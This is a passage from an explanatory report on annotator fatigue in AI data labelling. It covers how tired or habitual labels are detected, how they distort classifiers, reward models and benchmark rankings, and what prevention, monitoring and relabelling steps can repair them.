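With 15% copying, the Laz.R score for the Setswana labels rises only from 0.38 to about 0.40, while the mean run length rises from 1.62 to 1.9. Comparing the score with those of shuffled versions of the same labels might detect the rise, but a single cut-off for all labellers would miss it. Laz.R is therefore more useful for obvious patterns, such as alternating between left and right in a preference comparison. To find these patterns, a team should calculate Laz.R from the answers' positions on the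 screen.

Careless respondents also tend to favour one end of the scale. Of the Turkish students who failed the check item, 96.8% had chosen "agree" or "strongly agree", and Biemann and colleagues saw a similar lean towards agreement in their tedious survey. This resembles the drift towards approving labels in some labelling logs, and is another reason to track how often each label is used.

Labellers may also recover, which survey respondents have less chance to do in a single sitting. CODERS searches for only one change and, in simulations, failed to detect people who became careless and then attentive again, so it could miss a labeller who tires before lunch and returns refreshed. Searching each session separately would help, but each search would have fewer labels. At the pace of Bing's judges, roughly 84 labels an hour, 300 labels would take more than three and a half hours. With only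 60 items, CODERS still found straightlining and repeated patterns almost perfectly, but it detected very few people who answered at random.

Experienced workers can learn to pass checks without reading anything else. In the tedious survey, several people chose the same answer or repeated a pattern throughout, except on the three items that told them which answer to select. They overlooked the absurd statements. Annotators may likewise learn to recognise obvious gold items and read only those.

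Labelling teams can test these detectors on labellers' natural lapses, which the survey experiments could only imitate by telling people to be careless. If a team hides enough ordinary-looking gold items and repeated items throughout each session, it can check whether accuracy and self-agreement fall after the point where a detector places the change.

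## What tired labels do to trained models and evaluations

The harm tired labellers do depends on how many labels they get wrong and whether their mistakes lean in one direction. If the mistakes are random, a model mostly needs more examples to learn the same thing. But if they all turn "harmful" into "safe", the model learns a different rule, and more labels from the same tired people won't correct it.

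### Mistakes that cancel out and mistakes that don't

A classifier can end up more accurate than its own training labels. *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (2026) describes one trained to recognise farmland on 8.6 million pixels of an existing map. In an independent human check, 69.3% of the pixels the map marked as cultivated really were, compared with 86% of those the classifier marked. A stray mislabelled pixel still looks like others of its true class, and the classifier fits the dominant pattern. But the researchers point out that it would also have learned any mistake the map made consistently about a whole type of land.

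A short calculation shows why direction matters. Suppose a share *q* of careful readers would call a comment harmful, and a classifier learns to flag comments for which the share is above 50%. If a fifth of the labels flip at random, the recorded share becomes

0.8*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*)

Suppose a classifier learns to flag comments that more than half of labellers would mark harmful. If tired labellers sometimes guess at random between "harmful" and "safe", a comment that 50% of careful readers would call harmful stays at 50%, and any comment above 50% stays above it. With enough examples, the classifier still flags the same comments. If labellers instead default to "safe" a fifth of the time, a comment that a share *q* of careful readers would call harmful is marked harmful only 0.8*q* of the time. A comment at 60% drops to 48%, so the classifier no longer flags it or any other comment between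 50% and 62.5%.

### Preferences that look weaker than they are

Preference comparisons fall between these two cases. Suppose attentive labellers would prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time, and the platform shuffles which one appears on the left. A tired labeller who always clicks "left" picks A half the time. If a fifth of the labels come from habit, the dataset records

0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.74

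Collecting more labels of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the 74%. Shuffling does at least stop position from favouring A or B. The recorded preference would be 84% if A always appeared on the left and 64% if B did.

Reward models usually learn from such data through the Bradley–Terry model, which relates the probability of a preference to the gap between two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

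The reward gap is therefore the log-odds of the preference. At 80% it is ln(0.80 / 0.20), or 1.39, and at 74% it is 1.05, about a quarter smaller. The table shows the same calculation for other preferences, again with a fifth of the labels given by habit.

| True preference | Recorded preference | True reward gap | Learned reward gap | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 20% |
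| 80% | 74% | 1.39 | 1.05 | 25% |
| 95% | 86% | 2.94 | 1.82 | 38% |
| 99% | 89% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 54% |

The better answer still gets the higher reward, but the gap between the two rewards shrinks, and it shrinks by the largest proportion where the preference is strongest. For example, nearly everyone would prefer a polite refusal to instructions for poisoning a neighbour, but habitual labels would make that choice look much closer than it is. Developers therefore can't compensate just by giving the reward more weight when they train the chatbot, as they could if every gap shrank by the same proportion.

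*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) simulated similar damage by resetting the preference probabilities of 10% to 80% of the comparisons to near-even values, between 0.4 and 0.6. The more comparisons were reset, the worse the choices based on the learned reward became.

### Lost harmful examples

Suppose a labeller labels 10,000 comments, of which 1,000 are harmful, and marks a random fifth "safe" without reading them. Of those 2,000 labels, 1,800 are correct by chance. If she makes no other mistakes, her overall accuracy is 98%, but 200 of the 1,000 harmful comments are labelled "safe" and no safe comments are labelled harmful to offset them.

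Majority voting helps only if labellers default at different times. The table shows the share of harmful comments that a majority vote of three labellers would record as "safe".

| Share of comments each labeller defaults on | Defaults at unrelated moments | Defaults on the same comments |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 20% |
| 40% | 35% | 40% |
| 60% | 65% | 60% |

If all three labellers see the comments in the same order and tire towards the end, voting doesn't correct their errors. Agreement rates don't reveal the problem either, because labellers can agree more when they fall back on the same default label. Once labellers default more than half the time, voting makes the labels worse even if their lapses are unrelated.

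### Classifiers trained on wrong labels

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared random labelling mistakes with patterned ones. They used a model that sorts messages, for example by choosing which department should handle a complaint. They trained it on 2,818 examples and tested it on 1,065 others with clean labels. In some runs, they replaced a share of the training labels with random wrong options. In another run, each wrong label was the option that earlier models had most often confused with the right one.

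| Training labels replaced | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10%, at random | −0.2 points |
| 20%, at random | −3.4 |
| 40%, at random | −8.7 |
| 20%, with the most confusable option | −7.4 |

With clean labels, the model scored 86.9%. With 10% of the labels wrong, the drop in score was too small to distinguish from chance. Patterned mistakes in 20% of the labels lowered the score more than twice as much as random mistakes at the same rate, and nearly as much as random mistakes at 40%. For comparison, training on half the examples, all with their original labels, lowered the score by about two points.

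Each noisy condition had only one run. The researchers also used the test items to choose the confusable options, which may exaggerate the difference. A language model wrote all the examples and labels, so the results don't show how people make labelling mistakes. The patterned mistakes resemble those of a labeller who confuses "negative" with "neutral" more than those of one who presses "neutral" for everything.

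Safety classifiers also seem to tolerate random labelling mistakes. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) reports that a small moderation model lost 0.81 points of F1 for every 10% of training labels corrupted. F1 combines the share of harmful content that a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. With 30% corrupted, the model still scored 80.56. A second model lost almost twice as much per 10%. The errors were symmetric, though, so the result offers little reassurance about labellers who default to "safe".

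### Reward models trained on wrong preferences

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on 160,800 human preferences between chatbot answers after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in up to half of the pairs. When answers are shuffled, an annotator who clicks out of habit picks the preferred one half the time, so giving 20% of labels by habit has the same average effect as swapping 10% of the pairs.

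With 10% of the labels swapped, accuracy on the test pairs fell by only 0.9 points. The average reward gap was more sensitive, halving when about 16% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one. If half of the labels given out of habit are wrong, those rates correspond to roughly a third and two thirds of all labels being given that way. A team that tracks only accuracy could therefore miss a large loss of signal.

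Wu also swapped 30% of the pairs by selection rather than at random. The smaller model reversed 40% of a cleanly trained model's preferences on the test pairs when the swapped pairs had the smallest reward gaps, and 23% when they had the largest. A tired labeller who skims the answers will probably get the obvious pairs right and the close ones wrong, so her mistakes may do more damage than random ones. But this test is harsher than real skimming, because Wu swapped every one of the closest pairs, and random guessing would get about half of them right.

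As the labels got worse, the reward models relied more on superficial features. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped.

To see whether this affected the answers a user would get, Wu had a chatbot write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. A corrupted reward model picked the one it rated highest, and the cleanly trained model scored that choice. With half the labels swapped, which is equivalent to every label being habitual, the chosen answers were no better than ones picked at random. The corrupted model's own scores still kept rising as it had more answers to choose from.

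*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) comes closer to modelling fatigue. Labellers had recorded how strongly they preferred one answer to another, on a scale from −3 to 3. The researchers replaced some of these labels with random ones to represent tired, confused or inattentive labellers. In separate runs, they moved labels one level up or down. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a test in which guessing scores about 50%.

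| Share of labels changed | Random label | One level up or down |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 82.8% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 82.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 80.8% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 84.6% |

Scores fell gradually as random labels replaced more of the original ones. On a second benchmark, replacing a quarter of the labels made no difference, and replacing half lowered the score by 2.5 points. All the runs used the same random seed, so differences of a point or two may mean little.

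Each one-level change was equally likely to move a label up or down, so the changes largely cancelled out. The researchers still call them "systematic" and conclude that their method is robust to such errors. A labeller who always rates too high or always rates too low would be a different and probably harder test.

Larger datasets can compensate for some random error. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 generated preference labels differed from their noiseless versions, yet the results still followed the researchers' predicted trend, though slightly less closely. The researchers suspect that more samples are needed to average out the noise. More data would help least with errors that consistently favour one kind of answer, and none of these reward-model experiments introduced such errors.

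### Could a labeller's state enter the reward model?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, focus mainly on distress. They argue that people who label disturbing material under pressure might come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort, and that a reward model trained on their choices would then score such answers higher.

The argument starts by letting the reward that a labeller implicitly gives an answer depend on her state *s*. In that state, she prefers A to B with probability

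*p*ₛ = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ₛ(A) − *r*ₛ(B)))

The reward model never receives *s*. It learns from the average over all the states in which people gave labels:

*p̄* = E[*p*ₛ]

If labellers are either in their normal state or in one altered state, this simplifies to

*p̄* = *p*₀ + *f*δ

Here *p*₀ is the normal preference, *f* is the share of labels given in the altered state, and δ is how far that state moves the preference. In the earlier example of habitual clicking, *p*₀ is 0.80, *f* is 0.2 and δ is −0.30.

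If answers are randomly shuffled between sides, labellers who habitually click one side only pull the recorded preferences towards 50/50. It would be more serious if tired labellers favoured a particular kind of answer, such as the longer one. Suppose two answers are equally good, but tired labellers pick the longer one 65% of the time. If they produce a fifth of the labels, the recorded preference for the longer answer is 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.53, which gives it a reward advantage of about 0.12.

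This advantage is small, but it could recur in thousands of comparisons, and training can magnify it. Developers usually add a penalty for moving a chatbot too far from its starting version. With a penalty of strength λ, ideal training multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^(0.12/λ). This raises the odds by 13% when λ is 1 and more than triples them when λ is 0.1.

If labellers' states varied independently and had no overall bias, their effects would average out like ordinary noise, but a bias shared by many labellers would remain. Shared working conditions also make labels less informative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 labellers in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only about as much information as 48 independent people. This loss of information makes the bias harder to measure but doesn't increase it.

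In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadé and Procaccia (2026) analyse a related bias towards answers that agree with the user. They show that a reward model can learn to reward agreement even if the dataset contains users on both sides of an issue. Balancing the topics doesn't help, because labellers favour whichever opinion the user holds.

The labeller-state argument is a hypothesis and a plan for an audit. Nobody has measured the effect, and the numbers above are illustrations. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most evidence of strain comes from content moderators, with little from people who compare chatbot answers. They predict that labellers increasingly prefer unconditionally validating answers as they see more distressing material, but testing this would require companies' private records. They would consider the hypothesis weaker if labels stayed stable over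 time after controlling for topic, model version and guideline changes. Even if distress does have this effect, tiredness could change preferences in a different way or not at all.

### Inconsistent labellers and harm ratings

Some evidence suggests that less consistent labellers lean in one direction. In *Position*, a paper about whether preference labels reflect genuine preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The less consistent half gave ratings 13.2 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent labellers changed the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts.

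It's not clear how the researchers calculated the 18.6%. In their appendix, they repeatedly drew five labellers per prompt and compared the majority verdicts with those from the full group. Verdicts changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of labellers, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% could be the 17 prompts alone, if the dataset had about 91 prompts, or both counts together, if it had about 150. In the second case, removing the less consistent half would have changed only about 11% of verdicts. The researchers also don't report how many verdicts would change if they split the labellers at random. Some would, because a different choice of labellers can easily change the verdict when ratings are near the threshold.

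The researchers grouped prompts by theme and measured inconsistency by comparing how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied within random groups of that person's ratings. Inconsistency on this measure isn't necessarily a sign of fatigue. A theme such as self-harm can include both a request for methods and a request for safety advice, so a careful labeller might rate them very differently. The measure also ignores when each rating took place, so someone who was erratic from the first prompt would get the same score as someone who became erratic after two hours.

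*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) distinguishes three sources of labelling error: ambiguous items, stable tendencies of particular labellers, and changes within a person. Fatigue is one of many changes within a person, and the other two sources can produce inconsistent ratings without it. In a second dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, someone rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers think this happens because people have no real opinion about how good a "Hi there!" is. They also found inconsistency among labellers who passed attention checks, which suggests that carelessness isn't the whole explanation, although a person can pass a few checks and still tire between them.

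Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether removing inconsistent labellers would produce a better reward model. The more permissive labellers may have been less careful, or they may have had a higher threshold for calling something harmful.

### Wrong answer keys

Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key limit the score a system can get by answering correctly. Suppose labellers check 1,000 comments, of which 100 are harmful, but mark the last 200 "safe" without reading them. If the harmful comments are spread evenly, the key has 20 wrong answers, and a perfect system would score 98%.

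The same mistakes can also rank the worse system first. The table assumes each system does equally well on early and late comments.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful comments caught, out of 100 | 90 | 70 |
| Harmless comments flagged, out of 900 | 30 | 15 |
| Accuracy with a correct key | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| Accuracy with the tired key | 94.4% | 94.7% |

System A correctly flags 18 of the 20 mislabelled comments, but all 18 count as false alarms because the answer key is wrong. System B flags only 14 of them, so its score drops less. Random mistakes in the answer key would have narrowed the gap between the systems but left A ahead on average.

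Errors in a benchmark's labels can change models' scores much more than their ranking. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined a benchmark of images that models often get wrong. When the researchers also accepted corrected labels, the score of the best of 103 models rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. About half of that model's apparent errors had been on images for which the benchmark accepted no correct answer. Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was 0.90, which means that about 5% of the pairs of models swapped order.

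Other rankings are less stable. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) rescored 16 systems that turn questions into database queries. With corrected labels, 12 of the systems improved and the ranking changed significantly. On average, a system gained credit for 16.4 answers and lost it for 8.0. Neither study's researchers say that fatigue caused the wrong labels.

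Careless votes can affect leaderboards based on human preferences too. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) found that a chatbot could move by up to five places when 10% of the votes were poor quality, a category that included deliberate manipulation as well as apathy. In the search evaluations at TREC, the rankings of systems also differed between early and late judgements, though the order of the documents may explain that.

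The damage is hardest to notice when the same tired people label both the training data and the test data. In *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025), researchers put the same errors into both sets, and models appeared to perform well even when up to 25% of the labels were wrong. A moderation model that learned to accept borderline harmful comments would be scored as correct if the test labels also marked those comments as acceptable.

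### Systems labelled at different times

Bing's scores shifted with the time of day and after a few days of unusual labels, so it is unsafe to compare systems labelled at different times. The same problem can arise over months. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for either answer, a tie or "both are bad". The researchers used only models that had stayed the same throughout, so any change in the votes had to come from the voters, their prompts or the website.

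For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among 14 pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Comparing one model's 2024 result with a rival's from 2023 would therefore have put the first model at a disadvantage of nearly eight points, unrelated to its quality.

The cause in this case was probably rising standards. If voters had clicked at random more often, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner should have drifted towards one half, just as 80% became 74% in the earlier example. The share stayed flat in 2024. Some voters could still have clicked "both are bad" by habit, because those votes wouldn't affect the share. But people who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote, before they could have tired of the task.

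Unchanged models can also serve as a reference. When the researchers used votes on other models to estimate each month's change and subtracted it, the average rise in "both are bad" votes fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. This worked because the change affected nearly all the models alike. It would work less well for fatigue if tired labellers overlooked subtle faults but still noticed obvious ones, because the scores they gave would rise more for some systems than for others.

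## Preventing fatigue and repairing affected labels

Much of the advice on preventing fatigue comes from people who have run large labelling projects but have not tested it. The experiments on breaks mainly measured how long workers stayed, not how carefully they labelled. Repair is easier to check, because a team can have doubtful items relabelled and count how many labels change.

### Session caps

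Thomas and colleagues suggest it may be worth capping the number of documents a judge labels in a session or a day. They didn't test a cap, but the drift they measured at Bing gives a rough idea of the benefit. Scores rose by 1.09 points an hour, so labels would average about 2.2 points above the starting level in a four-hour session and 0.5 points in a one-hour session. A cap that kept sessions to an hour would therefore remove most of the inflation if a break resets a judge's standards, which the study didn't examine.

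Sessions can also be too short. In the street-scene data, disagreement with the majority fell for about an hour and a half before it rose again. If every break restarts that curve, the average log-odds of disagreement are lowest for sessions of about 2.4 hours, and a half-hour cap would keep annotators in the warm-up phase. The later part of the curve is based on few long sessions, so this result is a reason to avoid very short caps but doesn't establish 2.4 hours as the best length.

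In the Setswana campaign, agreement was lowest in the later batches, even though Abdulmumin and colleagues' activity charts show that the students split those batches into more sessions with longer rests between them. The students may have rested more because they were weary of the work, but a cap on session length would probably have changed little there.

### Short breaks and changes of task

Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues (2013), in *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows*, gave some workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk brief diversions during batches of at least an hour's work. The diversion was either a comic or a game in which workers could gamble part of their earnings at fair odds. The experiment had three tasks and three conditions, with 30 people in each combination.

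The table converts the researchers' regression estimates into the average number of tasks each person completed, assuming that the regression counted completed tasks.

| Task | No break | Game | Comic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating Wikipedia articles | 5 | 16 | 25 |
| Merging database entries | 13 | 17 | 36 |
| Identifying the subject of an image | 48 | 22 | 71 |

The game and comic breaks both kept people rating articles for longer, but the game caused people to leave the quick image task. The game's effect on the merging task and the comic's effect on the image task could be due to chance.

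Accuracy was slightly higher with breaks, but the difference was not statistically significant. Groups of 30 could easily be too small to detect a small benefit, and the breaks also affected which workers stayed. If a bored worker stays for another half hour because a break included a comic, she may add careless labels in that time.

*And Now for Something Completely Different* (Dai, Rzeszotarski and colleagues, 2015) is a follow-up by the same group. According to a reader's notes on it, *Crowdsourcing Workflows With Microdiversions*, workers could take a diversion about every ten minutes, either a dice game or an instalment of a story. Both diversions kept about 20% more people on the Wikipedia task, and neither affected accuracy. A team that wants to keep its labellers has some reason to offer such breaks, but neither experiment gives good evidence that they improve labels.

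Changing tasks could relieve boredom, but it can also make work slower or harder. In experiments on small writing tasks, reported in *Chain Reactions* (2016), Cai, Iqbal and Teevan found that people completed simple tasks faster after others of the same kind, and that complex tasks felt less demanding after work on the same text. At Bing, judges who switched more were slightly less accurate, though switching may not have been the cause. Switching between long blocks of work seems safer than switching after every few items.

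A better labelling interface might reduce the effort per item. Henley and Piorkowski (2024), in *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data*, built a tool that displays the guidelines beside each item, blocks invalid labels and shows earlier examples of a label on request. Ten people reported a lower mental load with it than with a spreadsheet, and took no longer. The researchers did not test whether the tool delays fatigue.

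### Pay and instructions

Hourly pay removes the financial reward for rushing, but it didn't prevent drift among Bing's judges or the Setswana students. Labellers paid per item lose money when they rest. At the pace of Bing's judges, a ten-minute break would cost a labeller the pay for 14 labels.

A team that requires breaks should pay for them. *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (2021) uses "invisible labor" to mean unpaid activities that workers must do to earn money or keep their jobs. Unpaid retraining and time spent contesting a rejection also fit that definition.

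Clearer instructions may improve accuracy more than a bonus does. In an image-labelling experiment reported in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023), people who followed specific rules were 85.6% accurate, compared with 74.9% for those who worked to general standards. A £3 bonus for accuracy added about two percentage points, but its recipients took longer, which raised the cost further. The researchers note that paying per image would stop the extra time from raising the wage bill, but labellers would then be unpaid for that time.

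### A separate order for each labeller

If each labeller sees the items in a separate random order, people who tire towards the end make their mistakes on different items, so a majority vote can correct more of them. In the earlier example, where each labeller defaulted to "safe" on a fifth of the comments, separate orders would cut the share of harmful comments lost from 20% to 10%.

The breast-screening trial tested a similar idea by reversing the case order for the second expert and found no benefit. But those experts' ability to detect cancer held steady through a session, so there was little decline to spread across cases.

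Random order may also keep people more alert. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) argues that repeating a label makes people tired and distracted, so they are more likely to mislabel the next item that needs a different label. Shuffling breaks up clusters of similar items, but it can't help much when 95% of items deserve the same label, because a random order will still contain long runs.

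Shuffling takes almost no work to set up, but it can remove context that labellers need. If the items are messages from conversations, a team can shuffle the conversations and keep the messages within each one in order.

For preference comparisons, the team should also randomise which option appears on the left. Thomas and colleagues showed 1,000 novices two versions of a search page, one with a green background that made the text hard to read. The green page got 32% of the votes when it was on the left and 21% when it was on the right.

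### The advice from the Setswana campaign

Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend four changes for future campaigns but have tested none of them. The change they emphasize most is having everyone finish a batch within a short window, such as 48 hours. At the students' median speeds, 500 tweets take between 75 minutes and just under three hours, so the window leaves time for rest. But students would still have other deadlines, and one with a test the next morning might rush.

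The likely gain is also smaller than the headline figures suggest. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that the students labelled twice within a minute, but 0.80 when the two labels were more than a minute and less than a day apart. Even if the short gaps caused the agreement, a 48-hour window would be more likely to produce a kappa near 0.80 than one near 0.98.

To get closer to 0.98, the researchers suggest shared online sessions in which everyone labels the same tweets at once. This could raise agreement without making the labels more accurate. Suppose three people each label 80% of items correctly in a task with two labels. If they work separately and make unrelated mistakes, any two of them agree on 68% of items, and their majority vote is right 90% of the time. If two of them follow the third, agreement rises to 100% and the accuracy of the majority vote drops to 80%.

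A team could test whether shared sessions improve the labels by randomly assigning some batches to silent shared sessions and others to separate work, then comparing the labels from each group with expert labels.

The other three suggestions are cheap:

- An alert when mean run length passes 1.8 would be useful if the team replaced the fixed number with a comparison against each labeller's own shuffled labels.
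- Repeating a few training items at the start of each batch would have a better chance of revealing fatigue if the team also placed different ones in the middle and at the end.
- Reporting kappa for every batch helps whoever uses the dataset, but it may come too late for the campaign itself. The team can't calculate agreement until everyone has finished, which took weeks in batch 7. Run lengths are available at once.

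### AI suggestions

In AI pre-labelling, a model proposes a label and a person accepts or corrects it. This reduces the work per item but makes it easy for a tired labeller to accept labels without checking them.

Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, tested AI assistance with 18 volunteers. Each volunteer marked the events in ten ambiguous videos and labelled each event, including whether it was normal or abnormal. For five of the videos, a model had already proposed events and labels. The researchers balanced the order of the two conditions so that practice wouldn't favour either.

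The model's suggestions cut the mean time per video from 190 to 146 seconds, a 23% reduction (95% interval 12% to 33%). Agreement between labellers rose from 0.62 to 0.67, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Their agreement with the human consensus barely changed, from 0.63 to 0.64. That consensus included the labels under test and labels people gave with the model's help, so it is not an independent standard.

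The volunteers left only 24% of the suggestions unchanged and relabelled half, though they deleted none. But the ten videos took each person about 28 minutes in total, so the pilot can't show what people do with suggestions after several hours.

If annotators begin to accept a model's suggestions by habit, their agreement can look excellent. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on a task with two labels, and two annotators are each right 90% of the time when they judge for themselves. The table is based on the assumptions that the annotators' mistakes are unrelated to each other's and to the model's, and that whether one annotator accepts a suggestion without reading it doesn't depend on whether the other does.

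| Suggestions each person accepts unread | Agreement | Accuracy of each person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 90% |
| 50% | 82.5% | 85% |
| 80% | 91% | 82% |
| All | 100% | 80% |

Runs of identical labels won't reveal that an annotator habitually accepts suggested labels, because the accepted labels vary with the suggestions. A team should log every suggestion beside the final label and look for long runs of unchanged suggestions. It could also hide the suggestions for a random tenth of the items. If an annotator's labels match the hidden suggestions much less often than the visible ones, the suggestions are influencing the annotator.

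### Cancelling labels that will probably be outvoted

Another way to reduce the workload is to collect fewer labels per item. Liao and colleagues developed a method that predicts whether a worker's next answer will differ from the majority and cancels the task if the risk is high. They tested the method in simulation, using the log of about a million answers about street scenes.

The method monitors answers for the first 36 hours without cancelling any. After that, it can cancel an answer only if the question already has at least three votes and less than 20% of them are in the minority. It then estimates the risk from the worker's record, the image and the type of question, and updates its estimates hourly.

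At its most aggressive setting, the method removed 35% of the repeat labels, saved about 92 hours of work and left more than 99.9% of the majority labels unchanged. Removing the same share at random changed more majority labels. With daily instead of hourly updates, the method could remove only about 13% of the repeat labels.

This saves money but doesn't treat fatigue. The fuller analysis included how long a worker had been active, but the simulation left this out because cancelling tasks would change it. The cancelled tasks were also scattered through each session, so workers wouldn't have had a proper break. The method preserves the majority's answer whether or not it is correct, and agreement in the remaining labels will look better simply because the method removes likely dissenters.

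The cuts were also uneven. At the 35% setting, 19 of 87 workers lost no work, while nine lost more than half. Losing that much work because of a prediction means a large pay cut for people paid by the item.

### Discarding or relabelling

When a team suspects that someone's labels got worse, it can discard all of that person's labels, discard only those made after the change, or have some of the items labelled again. In the Setswana campaign, discarding everything from labellers B and C would leave 3,555 tweets with only one label each. Discarding only their work from batch 5 onwards would reduce that number to 1,500.

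Discarding all of a labeller's labels makes sense if her work was poor from the first item. If she tired later, this loses good labels and may remove a viewpoint that nobody else in the team holds. Change-point detection can suggest where to start discarding, but its estimate is uncertain, so the team should also check some labels just before that point.

A team can check whether labels need repair by relabelling a sample first. It draws perhaps 200 items from the suspect stretch and 200 from the same person's earlier work, shuffles them together and gives them to someone rested who can't see the old labels. Some labels will change in both groups because people disagree about hard items, so only a higher rate of change in the later group points to a decline. If about 10% of labels change, a sample of 200 estimates that rate to within about four percentage points.

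For rare labels, a random sample may contain too few useful items. If the team worries that a tired labeller marked harmful comments as "safe", it should add comments that a classifier or a colleague flagged. It still needs the random sample, since the classifier and the colleague may have missed the same comments as the labeller.

### Letting accuracy change over time

A statistical model can reduce the influence of doubtful labels without discarding them. Liao and colleagues' fuller analysis provides a starting point. It estimates the chance *e* that a label differs from the majority:

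log-odds of *e* = image + worker + β₁*t* + β₂*t*² + controls

As before, *t* is the worker's hours of continuous activity. The researchers used this model to study disagreement, but a team could turn it into a repair for a task with two labels:

1. Take the majority label as a provisional answer for each item.
2. Mark every individual label as matching or not matching that answer.
3. Fit the model, which gives each label its own estimate of *e*.
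4. Give each label a weight of ln((1 − *e*) / *e*), so that more reliable labels count for more.
5. Add up the weights for each possible answer and choose the one with the higher total.
6. Repeat from step 2 with the new answers until they stop changing.

Suppose three workers each have a 5% chance of error at the start of a session. On the fitted street-scene curve, that chance falls to about 3% after 1.6 hours and rises to about 9% after four. A label made at the best point gets a weight of 3.4, and one made after four hours gets 2.3. Two workers at four hours would outvote one at the best point by 4.6 to 3.4, so a correction for time alone would change few results in that dataset.

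The model also treats both kinds of mistake alike, so it fits poorly when a labeller falls back on a default. Suppose a careful labeller is right 90% of the time, then starts marking half of the comments "safe" without reading them. She now marks 45% of harmful comments and 5% of safe ones "harmful", down from 90% and 10%. The ratio is still nine to one, so her "harmful" labels are as informative as before. But she now marks 95% of safe comments and 55% of harmful ones "safe", so the ratio for her "safe" labels drops from nine to one to less than two to one. A better model would estimate separate error rates for each label. Even without one, the team could keep her "harmful" labels and recheck only the "safe" ones.

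Such a model cannot repair the labels if all the annotators tire on the same items, because the majority would then be wrong and the model would score a careful dissenter as mistaken. Gold items or new labels can correct this.

### False alarms and pay

Platforms often block workers automatically when their agreement or gold-item accuracy falls below a threshold. Thomas and colleagues point out that a worker may fail because she is still learning the task, or because the people who set the threshold know the task too well to see what confuses others. They suggest offering training or asking for feedback, which may also reveal faults in the task.

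Even a good test will flag many careful people if carelessness is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 labellers are careless, and a run-length test catches 80% of them with a 5% false-alarm rate. It will flag 40 careless people and about 48 careful ones. If the platform blocks everyone flagged, more than half of those who lose their income will have been working carefully.

A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. With the same error rates, it would leave 32 careless people flagged and only two or three careful ones. Together the two checks would miss 18 of the 50 careless people, but the team can still repair their labels later, whereas a worker may never recover lost pay.

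### A monitoring routine

The order of the steps matters, because each one makes the next easier to interpret.

1. **Randomise.** Give each labeller a separate order, keeping items together where they need context, and randomise left and right in comparisons.
2. **Log.** Record the order, time and screen position of every label, any AI suggestion, and the version of the guidelines in force.
3. **Test the runs.** Within each session, compare the labeller's runs with shuffled versions of her own labels. Compare her early and late label mixes too, because shuffling rarely detects a fixed default.
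4. **Check the hidden repeats.** See whether self-agreement is lower late in the session than early on, and whether the changed labels move towards one answer.
5. **Relabel.** If both checks suggest a problem, have someone rested label a sample from before and after the suspected change. Repair the labels if the later ones prove worse.
6. **Talk to the labeller.** Show her the items and ask about the guidelines, the workload and her breaks before deciding what went wrong. Pay her for the work already done, and let her contest the result.
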